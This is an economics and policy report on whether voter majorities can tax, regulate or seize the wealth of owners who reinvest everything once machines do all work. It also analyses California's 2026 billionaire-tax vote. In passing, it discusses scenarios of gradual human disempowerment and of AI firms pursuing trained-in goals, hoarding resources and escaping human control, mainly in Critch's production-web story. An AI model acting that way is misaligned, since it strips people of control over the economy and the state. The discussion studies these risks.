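# Can Human-Centered Majorities Tax, Regulate or Expropriate Growth-Maximizing Owners?

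## The question and the five conditions for a yes

Economists and AI researchers use the term full automation to mean that machines can do all work, so production no longer needs human labor. Wages would then disappear, and people would live on what they owned or on what a government paid them. Suppose that every machine does what its owner asks, although much of the writing about such a future is about machines that disobey. Some owners would spend their returns on human ends, such as homes, medicine, schooling and long holidays, while others would reinvest nearly everything in more machines. The reinvestors' share of all wealth would grow unless something stopped it, and the obvious candidate is a government that answers to voters. Could voters stop it by taxing those owners, regulating them or taking their property, and could they still do so once the reinvestors held most of the capital?

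### Why the frugal come to own more

A fortune that earns a yearly return r, of which the owner reinvests a fraction s, grows by a factor of 1 + sr each year. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes that earn 10 percent, and one reinvests all of the return while the other reinvests half and spends the rest. The first owner is about ten times as rich as the second after 50 years and about a hundred times as rich after a century. This gap arises without either owner cheating anyone. The spender also gets richer, because a fortune growing at 5 percent a year is about 130 times larger after a century.

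The same calculation applies to whole groups. Suppose some owners start with 5 percent of all wealth and reinvest all their returns, while everyone else reinvests half. At a 10 percent annual return, the first group owns half of all wealth after about 63 years. If robots build robots and the return is 100 percent a year, it takes about ten years.

Compound interest has existed for centuries, yet no family owns the world. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that the need for labor explains why. Extra tools are worth little without extra people to use them, so each round of saving by the rich pushed returns down and wages up. The capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, has accordingly stayed between 20 and 40 percent in developed countries. Full automation removes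 this limit. Robots stay useful as they multiply, so the capital share climbs toward 100 percent, and whoever persistently saves the most gets further ahead of everyone else. If some essential task still needed people, the limit would remain, and wages could even take a larger part of income than they do now. This report's question assumes that no such task remains.

Someone whose wealth has grown 130-fold could still lose influence over the society they live in. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace people. This requires no coup or sudden leap in machine ability. Institutions have served people largely because they needed people's work and participation, and that need would fade. In the mild version, people stay comfortable and lose only their say over what the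 economy is for. In the severe version, machine activity bids up the price of land, energy and raw materials until ordinary people cannot afford necessities.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, narrows the claim. If AIs obey and own nothing, all income goes to the humans who own capital. Some humans must then stay powerful, and the remaining danger is that they will be few.

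### Who counts as a reinvestor

A principal is the person or organization whose instructions an AI carries out. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He called this property intent alignment in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns what the AI is trying to do, not how competent it is, and it doesn't require the operator to want anything good for other people.

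A growth-maximizing principal, or reinvestor for short, is an owner who reinvests nearly all returns in order to enlarge future holdings. The definition depends on this habit and purpose, not on wealth. The owner of a ten-million-dollar firm who puts every cent of profit back into it to make it bigger is a reinvestor, while an heir with forty billion dollars who spends the income on horses and hospitals is not. Over time, the firm tends to gain on the heir's fortune. Greed in the ordinary sense doesn't qualify either, because a person who wants ten yachts has to take money out of the business to buy them, which slows the growth of the fortune.

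A reinvestor also differs from a misaligned AI. A misaligned AI may hoard resources against its owner's wishes, and the remedy is to fix the AI. A reinvestor's AI is working as intended, because the owner wants the growth, so no repair to the software would help. In the talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) called the pure case "locust-like", because even the proverbial AI that turns the world into paperclips has a purpose for its resources beyond growth.

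A patient benefactor, such as a foundation that saves for a century in order to do more good at the end, is hard to classify. Until it pays the money out, its accounts look exactly like a reinvestor's, and the accounts are what a tax office sees. The definition excludes a benefactor with a payout date, unless it keeps postponing that date, which in practice makes it a reinvestor.

A human-centered majority consists of voters who want wealth and AI to serve people's lives and who outnumber the reinvestors. Each voter counts equally, regardless of wealth. According to figures Trammell gives, about a quarter of people in the United States have no net wealth and 42 percent own no stock, so the reinvestors could plausibly be a small minority. The definition specifies what these voters ultimately want but not which laws they support. For example, a voter who wants hospitals may still oppose the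 tax that would fund them.

### Where the question arose

On 31 March 2021 Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. In the best-known one, firms buy software that can do a manager's job. Firms that hold back fall behind, so nearly all of them automate. The most automated firms in materials, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with each other, forming a "production web" in which each firm aims, roughly, to maximize production. People enjoy cheap goods for a while, but production then depletes farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and the machines don't.

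In one variant, governments play a larger part. They demand regular reports from the firms, but some countries relax their rules to attract the web, and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax their rules too or lose importance. When people later ask officials to restore "human-centric production norms", the officials find no way to do it without civil war with the firms and everyone who depends on them.

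In a reply under the post, Christiano asked why any company would have that goal if it were aligned with its shareholders. Christiano granted that competition forces firms to produce and save a great deal, but said this does not determine who enjoys the proceeds. An aligned firm could automate fully, trade within the web, match its rivals' efficiency, and still hand over the money when its owners asked for it. A firm that refused would be misaligned, which obedient AI rules out.

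Christiano also doubted that differences in saving alone would matter much, estimating that if the average owner saves 99 percent and one owner saves 95 percent, the lower saver's share falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. Plain compounding gives a fall closer to a third. Christiano added that taxes ordinarily move far more than that from high savers to low savers, and that it was unclear what had happened to taxes in Critch's story.

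The example favors the spenders by assuming they reinvest 95 percent of their returns. At modest returns, the wealth of an owner who reinvested only a quarter would grow roughly tenfold in the time a full reinvestor's grew ten-thousandfold. Still, the question about taxes was a good one, and the only real answer in the story is that some countries relax their rules.

Christiano has the stronger argument about Critch's original story, because Critch's own text describes the firms' real objectives as by-products of their training, which is misalignment by any ordinary reading. Critch's most useful reply, late in the exchange, avoids this objection. It describes a society that wants to preserve human values but contains a subculture that cares more about growth. The subculture's machines obey its members perfectly, and the shareholders themselves want the growth. Christiano still wanted to know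 why those people would outcompete humane people who also invest. The answer depends on how much the humane people spend along the way.

*My Motivation and Theory of Change for Working in AI Healthtech* (Critch, 2024) restates the worry on that basis. AI may well be "aligned" in the sense that it obeys users who don't care much about humanity as a whole, and Critch guesses that 1 to 10 percent of people would willingly tolerate an economy that drops humans altogether. This group only partly overlaps with the reinvestors, since it also includes misanthropes and people who romanticize machines. But if the guess is anywhere near right, at least nine in ten people are outside the group, and in a democracy that majority should have some influence.

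### What taxes, rules and seizures reach

A tax takes money but lets the owner keep the property. It can fall on a flow, such as income, spending or an inheritance, or on a stock, the value of what someone owns at a given date. A wealth tax is charged on the stock every year, and a capital levy only once. The choice between taxing flows and stocks matters a great deal when taxing people who hardly spend. Trammell notes that even with a flat consumption tax whose revenue is paid out equally to everyone, capital still becomes completely concentrated.

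Regulation leaves owners their money and property but limits what they may do. A legislature can forbid a use (no data centers on farmland), cap a firm's size (no more than a certain share of its market), or limit a trust's duration (no more than eighty years).

Expropriation takes ownership of an asset, with or without compensation. Full compensation removes almost all of its effect in this case, because an owner who is paid the market price for a factory can build another.

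These instruments overlap. Trammell suggests requiring individuals to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth, as American law already requires of foundations. This would formally be a regulation, but its effect would be, in the essay's words, "a somewhat ham-fisted 100% tax on saving above some bar". Similarly, a wealth tax higher than the return on wealth amounts to gradual expropriation, because it forces its payers to sell some of their assets every year.

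### The hopeful argument

Optimists have some good arguments. Trammell expects that while democracy lasts, redistribution should get easier under full automation, because nobody would need the prospect of riches to motivate them to work, and because people regard income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2021 discussion, observed that the leading governments already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than human extinction. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* holds that if AIs ever earned substantial wages, humans could "easily" tax them at more than 50 percent. That last claim is weaker than it looks, because it concerns the earnings of AIs, which, unlike their owners, have no vote and no lawyers of their own.

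Spelled out, the hopeful argument needs five premises. Each comes below with a case in which it alone fails.

1. The measure, as officials actually enforce it, is strong enough to stop the divergence. Suppose a popular law makes every large owner spend 5 percent of assets a year, the American minimum for foundations, and everyone complies. If returns run many times higher than 5 percent, the reinvestors pull away regardless.

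2. A majority wants the measure. Suppose a wealth tax would work, and no owner could dodge it or block it. Voters who like their ever-cheaper goods, or who hope to be rich themselves one day, turn it down.

3. Owners cannot escape by moving themselves, their assets or their new investment. Suppose one country passes an adequate tax by a landslide and has an incorruptible ministry to collect it. The owners build every new factory across the border, and before long the country has an excellent law and little left to tax.

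4. Owners cannot bend government from within. Suppose nobody can leave and the voters are united. The owners finance campaigns, hire away the tax office's best people and threaten to stop investing, and each year the legislature adds an exemption until the law reaches no one.

5. Government still answers to voters when it does not need their labor. Suppose the tax works and the owners pay it in full, with no influence over anyone. The officials who receive the money command a machine police force, need nobody's work, and stop holding elections. The reinvestors have lost, and so has everyone else.

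The last case differs from capture by owners, because a government can ignore its voters without owing the owners anything. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. That is true even if its tax office is honest.

The answer is yes only if all five conditions hold at once, which is more demanding than it sounds. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three. But meeting one condition can make another harder or easier to meet. A harsher tax gives owners more reason to leave and to lobby, so a government that strengthens a weak measure can lose its tax base. A treaty that kept owners from leaving would let voters set a higher rate without fear of driving them away.

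The premises also have to hold for as long as there are reinvestors. At a 10 percent return, the reinvestors' share of all wealth grows from a twentieth to half in 63 years, so a legislature that waits that long faces much wealthier owners than one that acts at the start. Those owners may spend heavily on politics, because they would see a campaign against the wealth tax as an investment, quite possibly the one with the best return.

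## How high a tax would have to be

To meet the first condition, a tax has to stop the reinvestors' share of all wealth from rising. Their fortunes can still grow, as long as they grow no faster than everyone else's.

### The rate that holds shares steady

Suppose wealth earns a yearly return r. Reinvestors save a fraction a of their returns and everyone else saves a smaller fraction b. Without a tax, the reinvestors' wealth grows at the rate ar and other people's at br. Now the government charges reinvestors a yearly tax t on the wealth they held at the start of the year, and they pay it out of what they would have saved. Their growth rate falls to ar − t. If the government spends the revenue on things people use up, such as medical care, other people's wealth still grows at br. Shares hold steady when ar − t = br, so the rate needed is

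t = (a − b)r.

The government could instead hand the revenue to everyone else as capital that they keep. Let x be the reinvestors' share of all wealth. Each year the tax moves a fraction tx of all wealth to people who own the remaining 1 − x, which adds tx/(1 − x) to their growth rate. Shares now hold steady when ar − t = br + tx/(1 − x), and solving for t gives

t = (1 − x)(a − b)r.

Suppose the reinvestors own half of all wealth and save everything, while other people save half of their returns (a = 1, b = 0.5, x = 0.5). The two formulas then give these rates:

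| Return on wealth | Use of the revenue | Yearly tax on reinvestors' wealth | Growth of all wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Spent | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 5% | Given to others as capital | 1.25% | 3.75% |
| 100% | Spent | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | Given to others as capital | 25% | 75% |

Giving the revenue away as capital, instead of having the government spend it, halves the required tax rate because the tax slows the growth of the reinvestors' wealth and the grants speed up the growth of everyone else's. The rate falls less if recipients spend some of the money. With half of every grant spent, it would be about 1.7 percent at a 5 percent return. Grants also help less while the reinvestors own a small share of all wealth. If they own 5 percent, their taxes add little to everyone else's holdings, and the rate is only a twentieth lower than if the government had spent the money.

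If the return rises from 5 to 100 percent, the required wealth tax becomes twenty times higher, but it still takes the same half or quarter of the return. A wealth tax fixed by law at 2.5 percent would therefore be too low as soon as returns rose. A 50 percent tax on the return would adjust automatically, provided it also covered gains on unsold assets.

The last column of the table shows how much growth is lost to the tax. Without a tax, total wealth in the example would grow by 3.75 percent in the first year at a 5 percent return, and faster later as the reinvestors came to own more of it. After a century it would be about 72 times its original size, compared with 40 times if the government gave the revenue away as capital and 12 times if it spent the revenue. Everyone else's wealth would grow 40-fold if the revenue were given away and 12-fold if it were spent. The 12-fold growth is the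 same as without a tax, but people would also have had a century of public services.

These figures assume that both groups earn the same return. Trammell expects the rich to earn more, because the fastest-growing firms increasingly stay private and only large investors can buy into them. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. If the reinvestors earned 7 percent and everyone else earned 5 percent, the tax rate needed when the government spends the money would rise from 2.5 to 4.5 percent.

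Unequal returns also drive the simulation in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026). Taxes on wealth cut its Gini coefficient from about 0.63 to 0.15, on a scale where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. An income tax that funded a basic income left the coefficient almost unchanged. These results give some support for taxing what people own, but they don't test the rates above. The simulated economy still has wage earners who buy shares, which limits how concentrated ownership becomes, and its machines become less useful as they accumulate.

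### Whether returns stay high

The required tax is proportional to r, so it depends heavily on whether r falls as capital accumulates. In the past it did, because machines needed workers. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which confirms that capital has not easily replaced labor, at least in the United States. Once machines no longer need workers, r can stay high however many machines there are.

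Even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell expects the Gini coefficient for income to settle at perhaps 0.95. Differences in saving would raise it further. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

The economist Brian Albrecht thinks this endpoint is much harder to reach than it sounds. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that labor's share of income falls to zero only if machines replace people perfectly at every task or if capital accumulates without limit. For capital to keep accumulating, its return must always cover the value equipment loses as it wears out and goes out of date, which could be 30 percent a year for advanced AI hardware, plus the reward savers want for waiting, perhaps 3 percent. At those rates, people stop adding machines if the next one would earn less than 33 percent a year before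 these costs, and capital's share of income might level off at 70 or 80 percent.

Albrecht mainly doubts that full automation will ever arrive. The point about obsolescence matters even if it does, because r is the return after such losses, and a lower r reduces both the divergence and the required tax. The 3 percent reward for waiting applies to people who would rather spend their money now, which by definition excludes reinvestors. If returns fell to 1 percent, ordinary owners might stop saving while the reinvestors carried on, and the gap between a and b would widen.

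Albrecht also argues that workers end up paying capital taxes. Savers who insist on a certain return after tax will invest less until the return before tax has risen enough to compensate them. Firms then have fewer machines, and wages fall. A worldwide tax wouldn't prevent this, since savers can escape any tax on saving by not saving. This is a serious objection while people still live on wages. After full automation there are no wages left to cut, and if reinvestors respond to the tax by spending their money instead, the tax has achieved its purpose, though with some loss of growth.

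In *Dos Capital*, a blog post on Trammell's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic ("This is basic math") but challenges its premises. He asks why humans should still own the capital, why anyone should respect property claims of unlimited size, and why taxes should get paid. Assuming that AIs are obedient and own nothing answers the first question but leaves the other two open.

Mowshowitz adds that such a world would be so rich that a very small tax could keep every living person in luxury. This is probably right, but it concerns living standards more than who owns the economy. At a 100 percent return, a 1 percent wealth tax might pay for everything people could want while the reinvestors' fortunes grew by 99 percent a year. Mowshowitz would accept that outcome and sees nothing wrong in one person owning a nice apartment and another a galaxy. But he grants that people have good reason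 to fear that great wealth turns into power.

### Taxes on spending, land and inheritance

Many economists would rather tax consumption than capital. A flat consumption tax adds the same percentage to every purchase, now or later, so it gives nobody a reason to save less, whereas a tax on capital discourages saving. The economist Basil Halperin, interviewed by Benzell and Fradkin in the podcast episode *Basil Halperin*, called a capital tax equivalent to an "explosive" consumption tax because it takes more the longer people wait to spend. With a 5 percent return, a wealth tax of 2.5 percent takes about half of what a saver could have spent after 30 years and 91 percent after a century.

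Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, make the case formally. They prove that in an economy without labor, a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a one-time tax on the wealth people start with. A consumption tax of 100 percent, for example, doubles all prices and so removes half of everyone's purchasing power. If the government pays out the revenue equally and keeps raising the rate, everyone's consumption approaches the same level, and growth doesn't suffer at all. Korinek and Lockwood would tax ordinary returns to capital only if evasion or administrative costs kept the consumption tax too low. (A government could also impose the one-time tax directly, but owners would have to believe it would never come back, and Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, explains why such promises are hard to believe.)

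The proof relies on a standard technical assumption, the transversality condition, which in effect requires people to spend their wealth eventually. The value of their unspent wealth, measured in today's money, must shrink toward zero. A pure reinvestor violates this condition. Their fortune grows at the rate of return, r, so its value in today's money stays constant, and a consumption tax never applies to it because they never spend it. The fortune grows at r whether the tax is 10 percent or 10,000 percent. Equal payments to everyone don't change the outcome, because the money for them comes out of consumption, which becomes an ever smaller part of the economy.

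Taxes on land, minerals and other natural resources avoid slowing growth for a different reason, which is that taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. Halperin favors such taxes, but the base is small. Trammell puts the income from natural resources at about 5 percent of all income worldwide, and a tax can't take more than that because nobody would want to own land if the tax exceeded the rent it could earn. In the example where reinvestors own half of all wealth, even the smaller of the two wealth taxes has to transfer 12.5 percent of all income every year, so a resource tax would fall short even if reinvestors owned all natural resources and the government took all the income from them.

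This share could rise. When machines can make more machines, natural resources are the main thing that stays scarce, and Trammell expects nearly all income to go to the owners of those resources once robot factories and solar panels cover the planet. Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that nobody has a convincing answer to how long that will take. Korinek and Lockwood would extend the tax to other things in fixed supply, such as radio spectrum and satellite orbits, and to monopoly profits. Tax officials would struggle to separate income from these sources from ordinary returns on investment. For instance, the price of a farm includes the value of its irrigation system, and taxing that value would lead farmers to build less irrigation.

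Inheritance taxes come too rarely to work at high rates of return. If a fortune passes to an heir every 30 years and the return is 5 percent, a tax of about 51 percent would close the gap that opens over that time between people who reinvest all their returns and people who reinvest half. At a 100 percent return, the tax would have to take more than 99.9 percent. Just before paying it, the full reinvestors would own about 5,600 times as much as the others, despite starting with the same amount. Mowshowitz doubts that the very rich would still be dying by then, and companies and trusts have no deaths to trigger the tax.

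Trammell nevertheless favors inheritance taxes, because they seem to discourage saving less than other taxes on capital. People care less about their heirs' money than about their own, and around half of what they leave is money they didn't live long enough to spend. This argument is weakest for reinvestors, who want their fortunes to keep growing after they die.

Trammell also suggests compulsory spending, which can work on paper. If a law made the reinvestors spend (a − b)r of their wealth each year, their share would hold steady, as it does when the government taxes and spends the same amount. Growth would also slow by the same amount, but the public would not get services such as hospitals from the money. Mowshowitz expects enormous waste, with owners destroying resources to meet the target, and asks what would count as spending. Trammell concedes that some owners would choose things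 close to investment, such as research. Political donations would presumably count as well, in which case the reinvestors could meet the requirement by buying influence.

### Harvesting wealth that nobody spends

Korinek and Lockwood recommend consumption taxes for a first stage, in which people no longer work but still consume most of what the economy produces. In their second stage, most output goes into building more machines. This could happen because autonomous AIs own the capital and pursue their own goals or, they write, because the capital belongs to a few people who already have nearly everything they want to buy. Those people are close to being reinvestors, even if their AIs obey them perfectly.

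For this stage, Korinek and Lockwood treat taxation as a harvesting problem. A single AI entity owns all capital, spends part of it on purposes that no consumption tax can reach, and reinvests the rest. Each year the government takes a fraction τ of what the entity would otherwise reinvest, and people live on the revenue. A higher τ gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax later.

The best tax rate, τ, depends on how people weigh the future against the present. Suppose that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their welfare, and that they value welfare next year at a fraction β of welfare this year. After t years, tax revenue is proportional to τ(1 − τ)^t, multiplied by growth that doesn't depend on the tax. Total discounted welfare is then highest when τ = 1 − β. With the common estimate β = 0.96, the tax is 4 percent a year. This rate doesn't depend on the AI's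 goals or productivity.

The second part of that claim depends heavily on how willing people are to consume less now in order to consume more later. If they are less willing, fast growth becomes a reason to tax more now, since they will be rich later anyway. Under one common assumption of this kind, Korinek and Lockwood calculate a tax rate of about 11 percent for a 20 percent return. The same formula gives 31 percent for a 100 percent return.

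A high enough harvest would also hold the reinvestors' share steady, though it wasn't designed to, since the AI entity in the model already owns everything. At a 5 percent return, a 4 percent tax would be more than enough in the earlier example. Korinek and Lockwood tax wealth at the end of the year, after the return has come in, so at a 100 percent return, the table's 50 percent tax on opening wealth equals a 25 percent tax on year-end wealth. A 4 percent harvest falls far short of that, and the fortune would still grow by 92 percent a year. A 31 percent harvest would be enough.

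So a government could choose the best possible tax for its citizens' consumption and still let the reinvestors outgrow everyone else. Patience makes this worse, because a society with β = 0.99 would collect only 1 percent, to leave more for its descendants, and the reinvestors would grow faster in the meantime. In the model their growth is harmless, because the government can always collect next year's tax.

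Korinek and Lockwood apply the same two stages to taxes on AI. Taxes on computing hardware and robots are taxes on capital. In the first stage they would discourage useful investment and are at best a fallback, but in the second they become important. Taxes on tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies measure and bill usage, belong to the first stage. Korinek and Lockwood would charge them only on sales to final consumers and exempt businesses, as a value-added tax does. A reinvestor would therefore owe no token tax on the AIs it uses to design its next factory.

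Removing the exemption would reach that owner, but tokens are a poor thing to tax. Wossnig recounts the writer Dave Friedman's objections to the federal charge per token that the investor Mark Cuban proposed. AI companies decide how to cut text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without doing any less work. The price of a token has also been falling about two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed charge would soon far exceed the price unless the government kept lowering the charge.

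Chips and robots are a sounder tax base. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that software can be copied almost instantly but hardware has to be built, so hardware will be the scarce input and its owners will collect nearly all income. They conclude that only policies that target the ownership of this capital, or the income from it, can permanently reduce inequality. They recommend either a basic income funded by capital taxes or grants of capital to every citizen. Under the steady-share formula, a basic income that people spend requires twice the tax rate that capital grants do when the reinvestors own half of all wealth. They don't encounter this difference because they assume that, without new policies, each kind of wealth stays as unequally distributed as it is now.

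In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, the economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025) is less worried about what capital taxes do to growth. He wonders why an AI beyond human control would let anyone tax it at all. If humans remain in charge, some lost investment seems to him a minor concern in a world of abundance, a view that is easier to accept when growth is 75 percent a year than when it is 2.5 percent. He also points out that most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits, despite the standard theory against such taxes. He suggests they do so because taxing the owners of capital helps the public accept the economic system as legitimate.

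## Whether majorities vote to tax large fortunes

In a country where a few people earn a great deal, most people earn less than the average, so most would gain from a tax whose revenue the government shares equally among everyone. A standard economic model based on this observation predicts far more redistribution than democracies carry out.

### The rate a middle voter would choose

*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) models people who differ only in how productive they are and who each decide how much to work. The government takes the same fraction t of everyone's earnings and pays the revenue back in equal amounts. A majority vote sets t.

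The less people earn, the higher the tax rate they prefer, so the voter with the median income decides the rate. Half of the other voters earn more and side with this voter against any higher rate, while the other half earn less and side with this voter against any lower one.

Raising the rate by one percentage point costs the median voter 1 percent of their own income. In return they get 1 percent of the average income, less the revenue that disappears because people work less. If ȳ is average income and y_d is the income of the deciding voter, the best rate for that voter satisfies

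ȳ + t(dȳ/dt) = y_d,

where dȳ/dt, the effect of the tax on average income, is negative. A voter with exactly the average income gains nothing from sharing and chooses a rate of zero. Someone who doesn't work has no earnings to lose and chooses the rate that raises the most revenue. Even that is below 100 percent, because at 100 percent nobody would work.

For a numerical example, suppose everyone's earnings fall by a quarter of 1 percent whenever the part of each dollar they keep falls by 1 percent. The condition then simplifies to

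t = g/(g + 0.25),

where g is the gap between average and median income, as a fraction of the average. If untaxed incomes average $100,000 and the median is $60,000, g is 0.4 and the median voter chooses a rate of 62 percent. Average earnings fall to about $78,750, and everyone receives a payment of about $48,460. The median voter keeps about $18,170 of their own earnings, which brings their total to $66,630, and they work less than before. With a median of $80,000 the rate would be 44 percent, and with a median of $40,000 it would be 71 percent. A median voter with no earnings at all would choose 80 percent.

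No democracy pools 62 percent of all earnings and shares them equally. The model also explains differences between places poorly. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* tested the model on the American states from 1979 to 1991 and found little evidence that growing inequality led to more redistribution.

The people in the model own no capital, which matters because the source of inequality can affect how much voters want to tax. *Inequality and the Size of Government* (Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro, 2017) distinguishes inequality in wages from inequality in capital income, and argues that the second leads to smaller government if capital income is hard to tax. Voters who can tax only wages gain nothing from the gap between shareholders and everyone else. After full automation, all the large incomes come from capital, so the tax rate voters want will depend partly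 on whether they think the government can collect it.

### Why voters stop short

Elections are rarely about one tax, so someone who wants to tax the rich may still vote for a party that doesn't, because they agree with it about immigration or crime. Many people also think the rich have earned their money, and would feel it was wrong to take it even if they gained from the tax themselves.

Others hope to be rich themselves. The economists Roland Bénabou and Efe Ok showed in 2001 that a majority with below-average incomes can rationally oppose lasting redistribution if enough of them expect to rise above the average later. This can't be the whole explanation, since children of poor parents tend to have the least chance of rising in the most unequal countries.

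Some voters also fear that owners who pay more will hire less, or suspect that the government will waste the money. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) quotes Robert Swonger, an auto glass technician near Sacramento who planned to vote against the tax described below. He wanted billionaires to have less but doubted the remedy: "I don't believe taxing them out of existence is going to work."

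### Conscription and the taxes that followed it

Democracies once taxed the rich heavily. For their book *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage gathered two centuries of top tax rates on income and inheritance from 20 countries. They found that mass warfare raised these rates, while the spread of the vote and high inequality did little to raise them. The top rate of the American income tax rose from 7 percent in 1913 to 77 percent in 1918. Other countries that sent mass armies into the First World War also raised their rates steeply, and countries that stayed out raised theirs much less.

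Scheve and Stasavage offer a compensatory explanation, in which voters support higher taxes on the rich when they believe the state has already favored the rich in some other way. Conscription sent ordinary young men to the trenches while owners of capital, many of them too old to serve, profited from wartime demand. Campaigners demanded a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men.

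In these countries, taxes rose and the burden shifted toward the richest. Governments' need for money to pay for wars is a simpler explanation, but it would account only for higher taxes on everyone, not for the shift.

If Scheve and Stasavage are right, the outlook for taxing reinvestors is poor. Rich countries have already replaced mass armies with smaller professional forces and precise weapons, and a state whose machines did all the fighting would need no conscripts. Most citizens would then make no wartime sacrifice that could justify taxing the rich in compensation. The loss of every job to robots might count as a sacrifice instead, but the argument would be weaker because employers would impose that loss, whereas the state imposes conscription. Government subsidies for the robots would strengthen it.

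### California's vote of November 2026

A referendum resembles the Meltzer–Richard model more closely than an ordinary election does, because voters decide only on one tax. On 3 November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 percent on the net worth of billionaires who had lived in the state on 1 January. Its sponsor, the union SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, wanted to replace an estimated $100 billion in lost federal health funding. According to the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, the tax covered businesses, securities, art and intellectual property but generally left out real estate, pensions and retirement accounts. Ninety percent of the revenue had to go to health care.

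By the union's count, about 200 people with a combined wealth of $2 trillion would have paid the tax. In a model where voters consider only their own finances, such a tax passes almost unanimously. It was also small compared with what would hold wealth shares steady. At a 5 percent return, a one-time 5 percent levy cancels about two years of the divergence in wealth between an owner who reinvests all their returns and one who reinvests half.

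California voters rejected the wealth tax by 52.8 to 47.2 percent, according to the count reported on 9 November in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times what supporters spent. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, gave over $100 million. The union put his fortune at nearly $300 billion, so the tax could have cost him about $15 billion. If his donation raised the chance of defeat by even one percentage point, it saved him about $150 million in expected tax, which would make it a good investment.

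The tax also split the Democrats, who dominate the state. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it early and tried to negotiate it off the ballot. In June the union offered to cut the rate to 2 percent, but Newsom's office still called the tax fundamentally flawed. The state's Democratic Party and its Labor Federation supported the measure, while Planned Parenthood, the California Medical Association and the largest teachers' union opposed it. Senator Bernie Sanders held rallies for it across the state.

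Billionaires also paid to put two rival measures on the same ballot. Proposition 41 failed, but Proposition 42 bans new state taxes on financial assets, business interests and other personal property. Its text also declared void any conflicting measure on that ballot that received fewer votes, according to the California Secretary of State's *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes*. Billionaires gave it $159 million, according to Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, and its advertisements presented it as a way to protect pensions and retirement accounts.

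Proposition 42 passed with 51.3 percent of the vote in the Associated Press count of 13 November. That figure isn't certified yet, and the California Secretary of State's *Election Results* (2026) gives 11 December as the deadline for the official result. Only another statewide vote can undo the ban, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), so the union's plan to try again in 2028 has become considerably harder to carry out.

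The same voters approved Proposition 3, which makes temporary higher tax rates on high incomes permanent. The California Secretary of State's *Provides Permanent Funding for Schools and Health Care* puts the threshold at about $371,000 for a single person and the revenue at $5 billion to $15 billion a year. Washington voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted higher rates for higher incomes.

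So majorities will tax the rich, at least in some places and in some ways. But a reinvestor can largely avoid these taxes by continuing to reinvest. California taxes the profit on shares only when the owner sells them, so an owner who never sells can grow richer by billions a year and report very little income.

### Whether money or design decided it

Proposition 40 began with a narrow lead in the polls but lost six points of support in the last two months, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Tax the Rich -- Sometimes. California Voters Sent Mixed Signals With Ballot Measures* (2026). It finished less than three points short of a majority, so the opposing campaign decided the outcome if it caused at least half of that drop.

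Some of the fall in support would probably have happened anyway. The election analyst Paul Mitchell told Christopher (2022) that California's ballot measures often lose support as the vote approaches, because confused voters prefer to leave things as they are. Mitchell said opponents "just have to muddy the waters" and don't need to win the argument.

The billionaires, though, had the money to confuse voters. The ballot had three tax measures with consecutive numbers, two of them aimed at the third. Kiernan (2026), in *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes*, reported that the rival measures also forced the union to spend most of its available funds on collecting signatures. The union then had little left to answer advertisements that described the tax as a first step toward taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts.

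The measure's design helped its opponents. It exempted the revenue from the constitutional rule that guarantees schools a share of state money, and the teachers' union campaigned against it. The political scientist Thad Kousser called the focus on health care "an unforced error", because schools and other services would lose money if billionaires left and stopped paying income tax. The state's Legislative Analyst expected that loss to stay below $1 billion a year. Critics put the net loss at $25 billion over the long run, a figure that the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* repeats. The measure taxed people based on where they had lived in January, which was meant to limit losses from departures, but the California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire Tax Explained* warned of a likely court challenge.

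An earlier defeat suggests that campaign money doesn't guarantee a win. In 2022 Californians voted on a tax on incomes above $2 million, mostly to pay for electric cars and charging stations. The ride-hailing company Lyft gave at least $45 million to support it, according to Fox Business' *California voters reject a tax-the-rich ballot measure in midterm elections* (2022). Newsom called the measure a "cynical scheme" to cover Lyft's own costs, and it won only 42 percent of the vote. Proposition 3, by contrast, continued a tax that voters already knew, had teachers' support and came with a promise of yearly audits of the school money.

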